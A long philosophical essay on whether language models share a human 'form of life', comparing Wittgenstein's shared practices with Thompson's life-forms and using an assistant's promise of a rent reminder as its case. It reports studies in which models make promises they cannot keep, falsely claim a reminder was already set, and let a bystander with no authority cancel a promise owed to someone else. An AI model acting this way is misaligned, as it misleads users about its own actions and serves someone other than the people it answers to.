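# Whether language models trained on human text share a human form of life

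## The question, and the four judgements it contains

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from a large body of mostly human writing. People now ask them for advice, argue with them and give them tasks, and the models reply with recommendations, apologies, reasons and promises, in the words people use with one another. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that such words have their use only within a form of life (*Lebensform*), the shared activities and responses of the people who speak the language. The question is whether language models share the human form of life, and whether they have taken over human standards for deciding what to do or only the way people talk about those standards.

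Suppose a user mentions on Monday that the rent is due at the end of the week, and an AI assistant replies, "I promise to remind you on Friday." If a friend said this, nobody would ask whether they had really promised. Whether the assistant has promised depends on what promising requires and on what sort of thing the assistant is. A friend who promised would also have a reason to get in touch on Friday, whether or not they felt like it. What would have to be true of the assistant for the promise to give it a reason too?

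### How developers build an assistant

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages in making one. In pretraining, the network receives text from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words, and predicts the next small piece. An algorithm adjusts the connections so that the prediction would have been slightly better, and repeats this across the whole collection. This produces a base model, which continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given "I promise to remind you on", a base model may well add "Friday", and may then write the other person's reply too.

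Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it first on sample conversations, which teach it the format, and then on responses that people have ranked, which push it towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. During post-training, the model learns to simulate a character, or persona, with a name, a manner and the habit of writing "I". This makes it a little unclear whether the persona, the network underneath it, or the product that a company runs would owe the user a reminder.

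People meet the finished model in two main forms. A plain chat assistant runs when the user sends a message and stops once it has replied. An agent is a model inside what *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) calls a scaffolding: software around the model that supports sustained reasoning, planning, memory and the use of tools. A tool is any program the model can start by writing a request in the right format. For example, the programmer Simon Willison found in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (2025) that ChatGPT sets a reminder by calling a scheduling tool, and the system then runs the stored request at the set time.

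### What a promise needs

A promise presupposes that the speaker can keep it. A chat assistant without a scheduler cannot keep a promise to send a reminder on Friday, because it will not be running then. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment: a promise of later action that nothing in the assistant's tools or surrounding software can carry out. The paper distinguishes this from an unanchored promise, where a scheduler exists but the assistant never calls it, and from a false report that the reminder is already set.

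All of these occur in practice. Tang and colleagues gave four fairly small open-weight models 293 requests to do something later. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, the models failed in 45.9% of their responses, mostly by making empty commitments. The automatic checker raises some false alarms, but the rate stayed above 31% even when the researchers discounted all of them. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of responses. Its rate was low mainly because it told users that it could not do what they asked. It also judged its own answers, so the comparison is rough. Giving the small models a scheduler reduced their failure rate to 14.8%, though they still made some promises without using it.

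The same promise from the same model can therefore be empty in one product and sound in another. ChatGPT gained scheduled reminders only in January 2025. Axios's *ChatGPT can remind you to do stuff now* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still pointed free users to Siri, Google and Alexa at the time. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* now lists one-time and recurring tasks for free accounts as well. The ability to keep the promise depends on the software around the network as well as the network itself.

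The ability to do something is not enough for a promise, since an alarm clock can wake its owner on Friday without having promised to. A promise is owed to someone. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that only the person owed the act, or someone authorised by that person or by the governing rules, can release the speaker from the promise. Outranking that person does not in itself give a manager this power.

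Philosophers disagree about where the obligation comes from in the first place. The entry on promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their theories into four main types, and the Friday reminder gets a different treatment from each:

- On conventionalist views, a social practice of promising creates the obligation, so the assistant would have to count as a party to that practice.
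- On expectation views, the speaker owes the act because they have led someone to rely on it. The user's reliance is real enough, whatever goes on inside the model.
- On normative power views, people can bind themselves simply by communicating that they do so. The assistant would need that power, and presumably an intention to use it.
- On joint commitment views, the two parties commit themselves together, so there must be two parties capable of committing.

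Liberman argues in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that a promise expresses that the speaker has resolved to act, and that this resolve commits them. Ordinary human promises usually satisfy all these theories at once, so the choice between them seldom matters when a person promises a reminder about the rent, but it matters a good deal when an assistant does.

### Practical reason

The capacity in question on Friday is practical reason, the ability to act for reasons and to weigh and criticise them. We use practical reason to decide what to do and theoretical reason to decide what to believe. A standard of practical reason determines whether a consideration is a good or bad reason for acting, regardless of what the agent wants.

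Promises show how peculiar such standards can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes someone who has promised to drive a friend to the airport. The promise gives the driver a reason to go that other people do not have. That reason would be just as strong if breaking the promise somehow led five other people to keep theirs, so it is not a reason to increase promise-keeping overall. The driver also ordinarily treats the promise as settling the matter in advance, rather than weighing it against other ways to spend the afternoon. An assistant that sent reminders only because they earn good ratings would be doing something different from the driver, even if every reminder arrived on time.

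Philosophers have long disputed how far practical reason extends. On the instrumental view, it only serves ends that the agent already has. David Hume gave the classic statement of this view when he called reason the slave of the passions. On this view, people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, and to see that one desire will frustrate several others that matter more to them, but not to show that their ends as a whole are bad. The assistant would have a reason to keep its promise if and only if doing so served one of its ends.

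The substantive view holds that some ends are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit's example is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He makes no mistake about the facts and may plan very well, yet something seems wrong with his reasons. Defenders of the substantive view also object to Hume's followers that it is hard to see how a worthless end could give anyone a reason to take the means to it, since people could then create reasons by adopting pointless ends. They add that the norm of taking the means to one's ends is itself supposed to bind people whether they like it or not, so anyone who accepts it already accepts one standard that does not depend on what the agent wants.

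This dispute bears on the orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim about AI. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states it as the view that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so Parfit's man could be highly intelligent even if his indifference to Tuesdays is irrational.

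### Where the question comes from

Neo-Aristotelians such as Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson support the substantive view by tying the standards of practical reason to the kind of living thing that reasons. On their view, a wolf that will not hunt with the pack is defective, because wolves live by hunting together. Foot calls the corresponding merit natural goodness, and Schwartz (2017) explains in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation* that only living things and their parts, features and operations can have it. Human beings similarly live by depending on one another over time, and they could hardly manage without some way of binding themselves to future acts. On this account, a person who doesn't see a promise as a reason to act reasons badly *as a human being*.

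A language model is not a living thing. It does not grow, feed or reproduce, and it belongs to no species whose way of life could serve as a standard for judging it. Yet it learned nearly everything it can do from humans, who do belong to such a species. In 2012 Bostrom accepted that an artificial mind might inherit human motives if its makers copied it directly from a human brain. A language model instead inherits whatever human traits it has from what people have written, and nobody yet knows exactly how much of the human way of reasoning it acquires from that text.

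Human standards might apply to the assistant because of where it came from or what it now does among people. It might instead have its own standards, set by its makers' purposes or by what its training has made it. Or perhaps no standard of practical reason applies, and a missed reminder is a malfunction, like an alarm clock failing to ring.

### Four judgements

"Does it share our form of life?" contains at least four questions that can have different answers, though people often answer them as one.

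One judgement is whether the assistant takes part in practices such as promising, which are shared activities with their own standards for doing them well or badly. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that a model can match the regularities of human language without taking part in the use, correction and mutual adjustment that give those regularities their point. *Understanding AI* (2024) also draws on Wittgenstein but reaches nearly the opposite view, that models become participants to the extent that people include them in what they do with language. The second view gains some support if users rely on the Friday reminder, complain when it fails to come and cancel it when they have paid early.

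Another judgement concerns the assistant's life-form, meaning the kind of living thing an organism is, such as a wolf or a human being. A language model does not have the human life-form. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) argues, however, that an individual can come to share a form of life through immersion in its language, without the body or the physical experiences that gave rise to it. Somebody who has never been able to sit down can still recognise a chair because they grew up among people who sit. If that is right, the assistant's lack of a human body does not by itself exclude it from human practices. Having the human life-form also does not guarantee the ability to take part in them, since a newborn baby has it in full but cannot make a promise.

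The baby lacks a second nature, John McDowell's term for the habits of thought and action, including responsiveness to reasons, that a human being acquires through upbringing. These are added to first nature, which is what a creature is and needs by birth. Post-training looks a little like an upbringing. But the assistant might take part in promising, because people treat its words as promises and the scheduler fulfils them, even though nothing in the model responds to the promise as a reason. The worry is surface imitation, where the model produces the words people use when they apply a standard, but something other than the standard steers what it does.

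An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows how hard this is to judge. They placed six models in a simulated office chat, where each had promised a colleague to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. When that colleague cancelled, the small model Qwen3.5-9B did the task anyway in 69% of runs, and in the transcripts it acknowledges the cancellation first. The small models seem to have lost track of the promise more than misunderstood it, even though their behaviour looks like surface imitation, because a running note of whether the promise still stood helped them, while stating the rule about who may cancel barely did. GPT-6.1 Sol made the opposite error. It dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a different colleague, who had no say in the matter, told it not to bother. Adding a paragraph of office policy on who may cancel nearly eliminated this error. Its need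 for the policy sets it apart from a person who grew up with promises, but it could hardly have used the policy so well if it were only repeating the vocabulary.

The remaining judgement is whether human standards govern what the assistant does, so that a broken promise would count as a failure to heed a reason and not just as a fault in a product. A second nature would not guarantee this, because training might instil stable habits of responding to reasons that are not ours, such as a habit of giving priority to the latest instruction, whoever gave it. Taking part in the practice would not guarantee it either. According to Voorhoeve, Foot herself once held that people can recognise the requirements of morality, like those of etiquette, and still have no reason to comply. Someone with that view could grant that the assistant has promised but deny that it has any reason to send the reminder.

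Human standards might also govern the assistant even if it has nothing like a human life. Kantians hold that the basic principles of practical reason bind any agent that wills anything. If they are right and the assistant is such an agent, these principles bind it too, and they are "human" only in the sense that humans noticed them first.

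## Choosing the sense: shared practices or a kind of living thing

Whether a language model shares a human form of life depends partly on what "form of life" means. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, traces the German word *Lebensform* back to about 1800. Physiologists of the 1830s and 1840s used it for kinds of animal, and after Darwin it often meant a species. In 1905 an Austrian author published *Lebensformen*, a book about the manners of respectable society, including dining, sport and conversation. By the time Wittgenstein used the word, it could mean a kind of creature or a way people live together.

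The same distinction separates Wittgenstein's form of life, which is a matter of shared practices, from Thompson's life-form, which is a kind of living thing. Some writers use the two similar terms interchangeably. One tempting argument about AI is persuasive only if readers miss the shift from one meaning to the other.

### Wittgenstein's few remarks

Wittgenstein never defines "form of life" in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and scholars disagree about how often the book uses the term. Early editions had two parts, but when Hacker and Joachim Schulte revised the translation for the 2009 edition, they treated the second part as a separate, unfinished work and renamed it *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment*. Hacker therefore counts three uses, in sections 19, 23 and 241, while other scholars add two from the Fragment.

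In section 19, Wittgenstein imagines a language made up only of orders and reports in battle, and remarks that "to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life". Shortly before, he describes a builder whose whole language consists of four words for building stones. When the builder calls "Slab!", a helper brings one, and the word is an order because of what the two of them do with it. Hacker doubts that a battlefield language is so easy to imagine. He asks how the soldiers would teach it, and why people who can shout a warning in battle would hunt in silence. His doubt supports Wittgenstein's remark more than it undermines it, since anyone who tries to make the language believable has to describe more of its speakers' lives.

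In section 23 Wittgenstein lists things people do with words, among them giving orders, reporting an event, play-acting, translating, thanking and praying. Promising is not on the list but would fit easily. He calls such activities language-games, to stress that speaking is "part of an activity, or of a form of life". New language-games appear and old ones die out. The words "part of" imply that a language is less than a whole form of life.

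Just before section 241, Wittgenstein observes that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule. In section 241, an imagined critic asks whether human agreement therefore decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, which is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life". Two carpenters can disagree about the length of a table only because they lay the ruler along it in the same way and usually get the same result. Hacker adds that if people never got matching results, the practice of measuring would end. Similarly, a landlord and a tenant could not dispute whether the tenant broke a promise without broadly agreeing on what keeping one looks like.

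The Fragment opens by observing that a dog can believe its master is at the door, and asks whether it can also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. Wittgenstein suggests that only those who have mastered a language can hope, because the ways people show hope are "modifications of this complicated form of life". Hacker explains that hoping requires grasping what is possible but not certain. Nobody can hope, for example, that Wednesday will follow Tuesday this week. A user who hopes for a reminder on Friday depends on that form of life, including its calendar and its talk of what may or may not happen.

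The other use in the Fragment follows a remark about calculation. If paper and ink began to change in strange ways, people could find this out only by relying on memory and on other means of calculating. Those would need testing too, and testing has to stop somewhere. Wittgenstein writes that what people must accept, "the given", is forms of life. Another draft has "facts of living" instead and gives as examples that people punish certain actions, give orders, describe colours and take an interest in the feelings of others.

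The late notes published as *On Certainty* contain an isolated use of "form of life" in sections 358 and 359. Wittgenstein considers someone who says "I know that's a chair" and feels no room for doubt, and he would like to regard this certainty as a form of life. He immediately adds that he has put this very badly and probably thought it badly too, then describes the certainty as lying beyond being justified or unjustified, "as it were, as something animal". Because he withdraws the remark so quickly, it is weak evidence for what he meant by the term, though it does show him looking for something more basic than custom.

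Section 25 of the *Philosophical Investigations* does not contain the phrase "form of life", but every reading of the phrase has to account for it. Wittgenstein writes there that commanding, questioning, recounting and chatting belong to our natural history as much as walking, eating, drinking and playing. He could mean that chatting is as biological as eating, or that human natural history is largely a history of customs.

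### One form of life or many

Hacker takes the second view of section 25. He holds that there are many human forms of life, each belonging to a culture or an epoch rather than to the species. His textual case starts from the plural "forms of life" in the Fragment and from section 19, where a different language brings a different form of life with it. In notes from the 1930s, Wittgenstein also treats imagining a language as imagining a culture. Hacker's favourite illustration is counting. Some societies counted only "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many", and going on from 1,001 to 1,002 now feels natural because of schooling. On his view, even the Elizabethans did not share the form of life of present-day English speakers. Hacker also points out that Wittgenstein counts measuring and accepting mathematical proofs as part of human natural history, though neither is a feature of human biology.

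Newton Garver instead takes the same remarks to describe a single, biological form of life common to all humankind, as Moyal-Sharrock (2015) reports in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living*. On Garver's reading, the plural only distinguishes the human form of life from those of dogs, cattle and other animals. Section 25 supports Garver if the stress falls on walking and eating. So does section 206, where Wittgenstein says we interpret an unknown language by means of "the common behaviour of mankind". The remark about the dog that cannot hope also supports him, because there Wittgenstein compares dogs with people, not one culture with another. Garver admits that Wittgenstein sometimes meant cultural patterns, but does not think those uses decide the matter.

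Stanley Cavell finds both senses in Wittgenstein. What he calls the vertical sense distinguishes the human form of life from those of other creatures, and the horizontal sense distinguishes human societies from one another. Donatelli (2023) quotes Cavell's best-known passage on the subject in full in *Wittgenstein and Forms of Life*. In it, Cavell notes that we learn a word in a few settings and then use it in new ones, and that nothing guarantees we will all use it the same way. He thinks we mostly do because we share interests and feelings, a sense of humour, a sense of what is outrageous, and a sense of when an utterance is a rebuke, an assertion or an appeal. He calls all this a "whirl of organism". Some of these things look bodily and others cultural, and Cavell does not sort them. In Donatelli's simpler example, people count because they live among things like cats and pebbles, which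 do not merge as drops of water do, but how they count is a matter of custom.

Moyal-Sharrock sides with Cavell and borrows Gertrude Conway's formula that there is one human form of life and many forms of human life. The objection to Hacker is that differences between cultures do not show that they have nothing in common, and some of what they have in common is itself social. John Canfield, whom Moyal-Sharrock quotes, suggests that every known culture has customs of greeting, requesting, refusing, make-believe, claiming possessions and stating intentions. This also counts against Garver, since a purely biological human form of life would leave out language, which he himself takes to define it.

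The two-sided reading fits the texts best because it accounts for both sections 19 and 23, which are about the variety of languages, and the remark on hope, which sets people apart from dogs. Its drawback is that it leaves "form of life" imprecise. Hacker accepts the same imprecision when he says that nobody can decide whether two peoples share a form of life unless they have a particular question in view.

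It also suits the rent reminder. Only some human societies have rent, calendar weeks and chat windows. If Canfield is right about stating intentions, all of them may well have the practice of telling others what one is going to do so that they can count on it. Beneath both are the lives of creatures who forget things, worry about money and need somewhere to sleep. The assistant could have a large share in the local customs, an uncertain share in the stating of intentions and no share in the creatures' lives. "Does it share our form of life?" can then have an answer that comes in degrees. Garver's reading makes such an answer difficult, and Hacker's turns the question into one about whose culture the assistant has joined.

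### Thompson's life-form

None of these readings gives a way to judge whether an individual is a good or bad specimen of its kind. Thompson (1995) offers one in *The Representation of Life*. He thinks biology textbooks are wrong to define life by a list of signs such as growth, organisation and response to stimuli, and he looks instead at the sentences in field guides and nature documentaries.

The narrator of a documentary says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, while the film shows three. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can finish the story with another family without deceiving anyone, because the narrator's sentences describe the bobcat in general, not that particular mother. Thompson calls such sentences natural-historical judgements and gives them the standard form "The S is (or has, or does) F". His stock example is "The domestic cat has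 four legs." Their present tense is odd because it places events in the course of a life ("in spring", "in infancy") but not on any date.

The field guide's generalisation allows exceptions, since it can still be true if a cat called Tibbles has three legs.

It is also not a claim about most cats, although most cats do have four legs. "The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true, yet most mayflies die long before they breed. Thompson makes the same point in *Apprehending Human Form* with an imaginary jellyfish that lays hundreds of eggs. If most of those eggs developed as the textbook says "the egg" develops, jellyfish would soon fill the sea. These judgements also combine differently from claims about majorities. "The S is F" and "The S is G" together imply that the S is both F and G, but if 60% of cats are F and 60% are G, as few as 20% may be both. Joining enough natural-historical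 judgements together could even produce a true description of the cat that no actual cat has ever fully met.

Reading the sentence as "cats have four legs unless something interferes" is circular, because we must already know how a kind of animal lives to say what counts as interference. A bobcat cub dies if left alone and grows if its mother nurses it. We don't regard the nursing as outside interference, but only because we already know how bobcats live. A caterpillar, by contrast, starts eating by itself. Adding "in normal conditions" doesn't solve the problem either. In "water is liquid in normal conditions", the normal conditions are the temperatures that suit us, whereas the conditions in which bobcats breed are simply more facts about bobcats.

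The remaining suggestion is that "The horse has four legs" really means that horses *ought* to have four legs. Thompson replies that a bare "ought" is too loose, since some people would say that every cockroach ought to die. The relevant sense is what a horse ought to have considering only that it is a horse, and this brings back the description of the kind. He therefore explains the "ought" by the description:

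- The domestic cat has four legs.
- This cat does not have four legs; it has three.
- So this cat is defective in that it does not have four legs.

The first line states a fact about the kind, and the second states a fact about an individual. The conclusion is a judgement of what Thompson calls natural defect. He contrasts it with a made-up rule for oddness: most A's are F, this A is not F, so this A is odd. What most A's are like has little bearing on this one, but how cats live bears directly on this cat, because we already relied on it when we called the thing a cat and those things its legs.

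Suppose a diver finds a jellyfish and takes it for a cross jelly, a species the diver knows. It seems badly deformed, with stunted tentacles and too many mouths. Then the diver finds the whole reef full of them. The animal belongs to a new species, the umbrella jelly, and is healthy apart from a few broken tentacles. Its body has not changed, but the diver now judges it by the standard of a different kind.

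Calling a living thing "defective" is not an insult here, and there are other standards for judging it. Thompson mentions trees that are deformed as Japanese black pines but win prizes at bonsai shows.

### How the two concepts come apart

People understandably confuse a form of life with a life-form, because both supply the surroundings that make an event what it is. Anyone can throw a ball or swing a stick, but, as Thompson recalls from John Rawls, nobody can steal a base unless the game of baseball exists. Similarly, cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but only growth in a condor. In section 250, Wittgenstein imagines training a dog to howl as if it were in pain, though the surroundings that would make this a pretence are missing. A promise also depends on its surroundings, and the question is whether they resemble the rules of baseball or the life cycle of the condor.

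| | Form of life | Life-form |
|---|---|---|
| How one comes to belong | By training, usually by growing up among people who act and respond in these ways | By being an organism of that kind, from the start |
| What counts as failure | A mistake, which other participants can correct | A natural defect |
| Can an outsider join? | Yes, if the newcomer shares enough of the responses | No |
| Could an artefact belong? | Wittgenstein's remarks leave this open | Only if it were a living thing |

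Practices and life-forms differ on failure more than the table row shows. A practice needs most people to get it right most of the time. If nearly everybody broke their promises, the practice of promising would soon end. A life-form allows for more failure. Thompson grants that many of the features in a natural history must appear in many individuals, but any single feature may be as rare as breeding is among mayflies. Failure also has different consequences for the individual. A child who keeps confusing promises with wishes has not yet learned to promise, and at some point we would say that the child makes no promises, rather than bad ones. But a cat with only two or three legs is still fully a cat.

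An outsider can join a form of life by learning if the term means shared practices, but not if it means a kind of living thing. Wittgenstein illustrates the first sense with a traveller in a strange country who works out the language by guessing, sometimes wrongly, at what the inhabitants mean. His remark that we could not understand a talking lion suggests that guessing has its limits. For the second sense, Thompson considers captive chimpanzees that learn the beginnings of American Sign Language. They do not become partly human. He even suspects that the training deforms them as chimpanzees, and compares it to the binding of women's feet in China.

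Descriptions of artefacts resemble natural history in some ways. "The carburettor mixes the air and fuel" is general and says what a part is for, as a statement about a species might. But according to Thompson, techniques depend on somebody's knowing them, and species do not. A way of baking bread that nobody has thought of is only a possible one, while many species exist that nobody has noticed. Still, being designed does not in itself rule out having a life-form. Thompson imagines God creating a species in order to have more pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela River. That purpose would not be part of the animal's natural history, and its organs would still be for whatever they do in its life. A language model lacks a life-form because it is not an organism, and it would lack one even if nobody had built it.

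Thompson denies that a particle-for-particle copy of him, produced by accident when lightning strikes a swamp, would be alive. On his view it would not even have arms, because nothing settles whether the things at its sides are arms, deformed legs or mutilated wings. Readers may find this hard to believe, since the copy would presumably walk and talk as he does. If Thompson is right, though, even a perfect physical likeness to a human being does not give something the human life-form, and an assistant that resembles people only in its sentences is much further from having it.

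### The argument that slides from one to the other

With both concepts in hand, one can write out an argument that seems to show very quickly that human standards bind language models:

1. Language models use our language.
2. To share a language is to share a form of life.
3. So language models share the human form of life.
4. Human standards of practical reason come from the human life-form.
5. So those standards bind language models.

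The sense of "form of life" shifts from shared activities in lines 2 and 3 to a kind of organism in line 4. On the neo-Aristotelian view in line 4, reasoning badly is a natural defect, somewhat like lameness. The conclusion follows only if whatever shares our activities also has our life-form, and nobody has given a reason to think so. The slip is easy to make because German has one word for both ideas and Thompson often writes "form of life" when he means a species.

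A parallel argument shows the fault. Suppose someone argued that models share our form of life because they use our language, that the standards for healthy human teeth come from the human life-form, and that a model is therefore defective because it has no teeth. This is obviously wrong. Anyone who accepts the original argument must think that practical reason differs from teeth in some way that lets its standards apply to models, but the original argument doesn't include that claim.

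Lines 1 and 2 have problems too. Section 19 ties each language to a form of life, but line 2 makes the stronger claim that whatever uses the language has the whole form of life. Moyal-Sharrock insists that for Wittgenstein language is only a part of a form of life. And "use" in line 1 is broad enough to include both a friend's promise and a parrot's greeting.

An honest version of the argument would have to use only one of the two senses. One option is to leave out the life-form and claim that some standards of practical reason belong to practices and bind whoever takes part in them. On this version, the promise gives the assistant a reason to send the reminder because promising is a practice in which promises count as reasons. This version needs evidence that the assistant really takes part, beyond producing the right words. It also needs an argument, against Foot's earlier view, that the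 standards of a practice give its participants reasons. Even with both, the conclusion would be narrower than line 5, covering only promising and practices like it. It would not show, for instance, that the assistant ought to care about its own future in the way a prudent person does.

Or the argument could keep the life-form as the source of the standards and add the premise that whatever takes part in practices that grew out of a life-form comes under that life-form's standards. Thompson supports part of this when he remarks in a footnote that any practice presupposes a life-form. But a practice can depend on human beings without everything that has a role in it being subject to human standards of health. Baseball presupposes creatures with arms, yet a pitching machine that throws wildly in batting practice has a mechanical fault, not a medical problem. Thompson's own view makes the added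 premise harder to defend, since he allows that other kinds of reasoning animal might have other standards of practical reason.

People who dismiss language models sometimes make the same mistake in reverse, confusing a life-form with a form of life. They argue that the assistant's "I promise" is just noise because a model lacks the human life-form and words have their use only within the human form of life. That conclusion needs the further premise that only organisms of our kind can take part in our practices, but Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, reads Wittgenstein as leaving room for a machine that shares the human form of life without being alive.

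## Judging whether a model takes part in human practices

If a form of life is a matter of shared practices, we can check whether an AI assistant shares any of ours by looking at what it does among people. Sunday Grève discusses an example of Wittgenstein's that shows what to look for. Someone points at a blue vase and means its shape, not its colour. What they mean depends on the circumstances, especially what happened before and after. If they had just been comparing vases with jugs, they probably meant the shape. No special movement of the hand makes the difference, and no single experience goes with every case of pointing at a shape.

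An actor can say "I promise to remind you on Friday" on stage, and a student can say it to practise English, without promising anything. To find out whether an assistant takes part in promising or only produces the sentence, we have to look at the context.

### Four checks

Four things in the surroundings are fairly easy to look for:

- Other people take up what the speaker says. The user stops setting an alarm because the assistant has promised a reminder.
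- Correction runs both ways. The user can tell the assistant that Friday is a bank holiday, and the assistant can tell the user that the lease gives a different date.
- People can hold the speaker to its word. If no reminder comes, the user can complain to the speaker, who can explain, apologise and put things right.
- The speaker's words connect with what it does before and after. It looks up the date before it promises, and it sends a message when Friday comes.

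The list includes correction because, as Wittgenstein argued, people can follow a rule together only if they mostly agree in their judgements about particular cases.

The checks test whether a speaker takes part in promising, not how well it does so. A friend who often forgets promises still passes them all, because we blame the friend for forgetting, but a parrot that has learned to say "I promise" fails every one. The checks don't settle whether the speaker treats the promise as a reason to act, because a clever surface imitation might pass them for a long time.

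### The reminder in three kinds of system

A base model, which has only been pretrained, fails every check. Shanahan (2022) explains in *Talking About Large Language Models* that anyone who uses such a model is asking it how a text is likely to continue. When it completes the promise with "Friday", the developer has a sample of text and does not expect a message. If the next sample is "Tuesday", nobody has broken a promise or changed their mind.

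A chat assistant without memory does better, but only while the conversation lasts. The user may rely completely on its promise of a reminder for Friday, and each side can correct the other about the date. When the user opens a new chat the following week to complain, the assistant has no record of the promise or the corrections. It may well apologise, but it might apologise just as readily to a user who had invented the promise. Without a scheduler, it also has no way to send the reminder. This assistant can take part in a discussion of the rent, where question, answer and correction follow within minutes, but not in promising a reminder for Friday.

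A 2026 agent with memory and tools can open the lease, find the due date, schedule the reminder and save a note about it. If the user corrects the date on Wednesday, the agent updates the note, and the correction still applies on Friday. If the reminder doesn't arrive, the user can point to the record, and the agent can look for the fault and set another reminder.

Holding the agent to its word is still the weak point. Its memory is a file that the user or the company can edit, and the company may replace the model between Monday and Friday. A friend who lets people down loses their trust and usually minds. When an agent does, the user withdraws a permission or the company loses a customer, but it's unclear that the agent itself has lost anything. Agents can also be confused about whom they answer to. In the office experiment by Wei and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol let a bystander cancel an obligation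 it had to someone else.

| | Base model | Chat assistant without memory | Agent with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others take up what it says | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correction runs both ways | No | Within one conversation | Yes, and corrections can last |
| People can hold it to its word | No | Hardly, since it keeps no record | In part: it can explain and repair, but has little to lose |
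| Its words connect with what it does | No | Only within the conversation | Yes, as far as its tools reach |

### Programs and living bodies

Many philosophers would deny that even the agent takes part in anything. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, divides those who have brought Wittgenstein into debates about AI into antagonists and compatibilists. The best-known antagonist is Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He argued that artificial intelligence would require formalising the human form of life, which means stating it in terms a computer could run. He thought this might well be impossible and concluded that the human form of life "cannot be programmed".

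Developers of language models programmed a procedure that learns from text, and did not try to write down everything people know about promising. Dreyfus may be right that nobody could write all of that down, but this does not settle what a model can learn. *Asymmetric Communication* points out that Dreyfus also criticised AI based on learning networks, arguing that recognising patterns is not intelligence if it is cut off from a life in the world. That criticism applies to language models, but less fully to an agent than to a base model, because an agent that checks a lease and sends a message on the right day is not entirely cut off.

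Thomas Fuchs, whom Sunday Grève quotes at length, gives a more direct reason for excluding machines. Fuchs holds that people understand one another's words against a background of shared facts: they are born and grow, they need air, food and warmth, they sleep, and they die. An organism has to keep itself in balance to survive, and it feels this as hunger, thirst, pain or pleasure. Fuchs thinks that all higher mental functions rest on this feeling of being alive. He concludes that a robot, which has no such feeling, cannot belong to the form of life that people share. He also thinks that a machine could never be alive, because it is not autopoietic, meaning it does not produce and maintain itself as an organism does.

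Sunday Grève replies that biologists still disagree about what life is, and that the inventors of the term "autopoiesis" introduced it in the phrase "autopoietic machine". Neither point supports the case for language models, which clearly do not maintain themselves as autopoietic systems do. The better question is whether every human practice needs living participants.

Some human practices plausibly do require participants who share a human form of life. When somebody tells a widow "I know how you feel", it matters a great deal whether the speaker has ever lost anyone or could. Fuchs's view also explains part of the value of a friend's promise to remind the user about the rent. The friend has rent to pay too and will have to remember the user's during a busy week, whereas an assistant that makes the same promise gives up nothing. Yet the assistant's reminder still works. The rent matters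 to the user because the user needs somewhere to live, but it is hard to see why the sender of the reminder must need that too.

### Going to have a look

In a 2022 paper, Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, examines the use of the word "know". Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a simple question-answering system. Both say Burundi. Bob understands that Alice asked, that she will hear his answer, and that it will affect what she believes. He can also check his answer by looking at a map, asking somebody who has been there, or debating it with Alice. The system can do none of this. Shanahan concludes that it cannot take a full part in the "language game of truth", because it does not inhabit the world that its users share. He adds that the form of life that underlies people's trust in one another is missing.

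In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he did not mean that language models are *just* predictors of the next word and so could never have beliefs, as some readers thought. He asks when we can use a word like "belief" without caveats, and he thinks the need for caveats shrinks as a system gains abilities. A bare model is completely passive, so talk of its beliefs is misleading. A simple chatbot does something, but it can't go and check whether a nearby pot is full of water. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages and run programs come closer to justifying the word, and robots come closer still. According to Shanahan, "belief" applies most naturally when someone finds something out and then speaks and acts differently.

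An agent with no body cannot look into a pot, but it may be able to check a bank account to see whether the rent has gone out, which is a fact about the world it shares with the user. Suppose the agent checks on Friday morning, finds that the user paid on Wednesday, and reports this instead of sending the reminder. It has then adjusted its words and conduct to what it found, much as a person would after looking into the pot. By the standard Shanahan sets out in 2024, a description of such an agent needs far fewer caveats than a description of the question-answering system of 2022.

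Access to the world does not remove all of Shanahan's worries. His 2022 paper discusses SayCan, a robot in which a language model suggested steps towards a goal, such as finding a sponge, while another module judged which steps were possible. SayCan could act, but it had learned language from text alone and not by talking to people while doing things with them. It also used language for very little. Agents now use language for much more, though they still learn it mostly from text. Penco draws the same contrast with children, who begin with perception, emotion and physical contact and reach abstract ideas only after years, while a model starts from the finished products of a civilisation. Children and models therefore arrive at a practice in very different ways, but it does not follow that only children can take part, just as an adult who learned French from books can still have an argument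 in French.

### Who answers for a broken promise

*Asymmetric Communication* puts the obstacle somewhere that more tools cannot reach. The paper identifies three conditions that hold whenever people deal with language models:

- People alone decide whether what the model produces is correct.
- People alone bear responsibility for it.
- What the model produces counts for something only if people take it up.

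These conditions are based on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. When speakers assert something, they take on a commitment, and they keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. A model can produce sentences that would serve as moves in such an exchange, but only people keep score of the commitments and entitlements.

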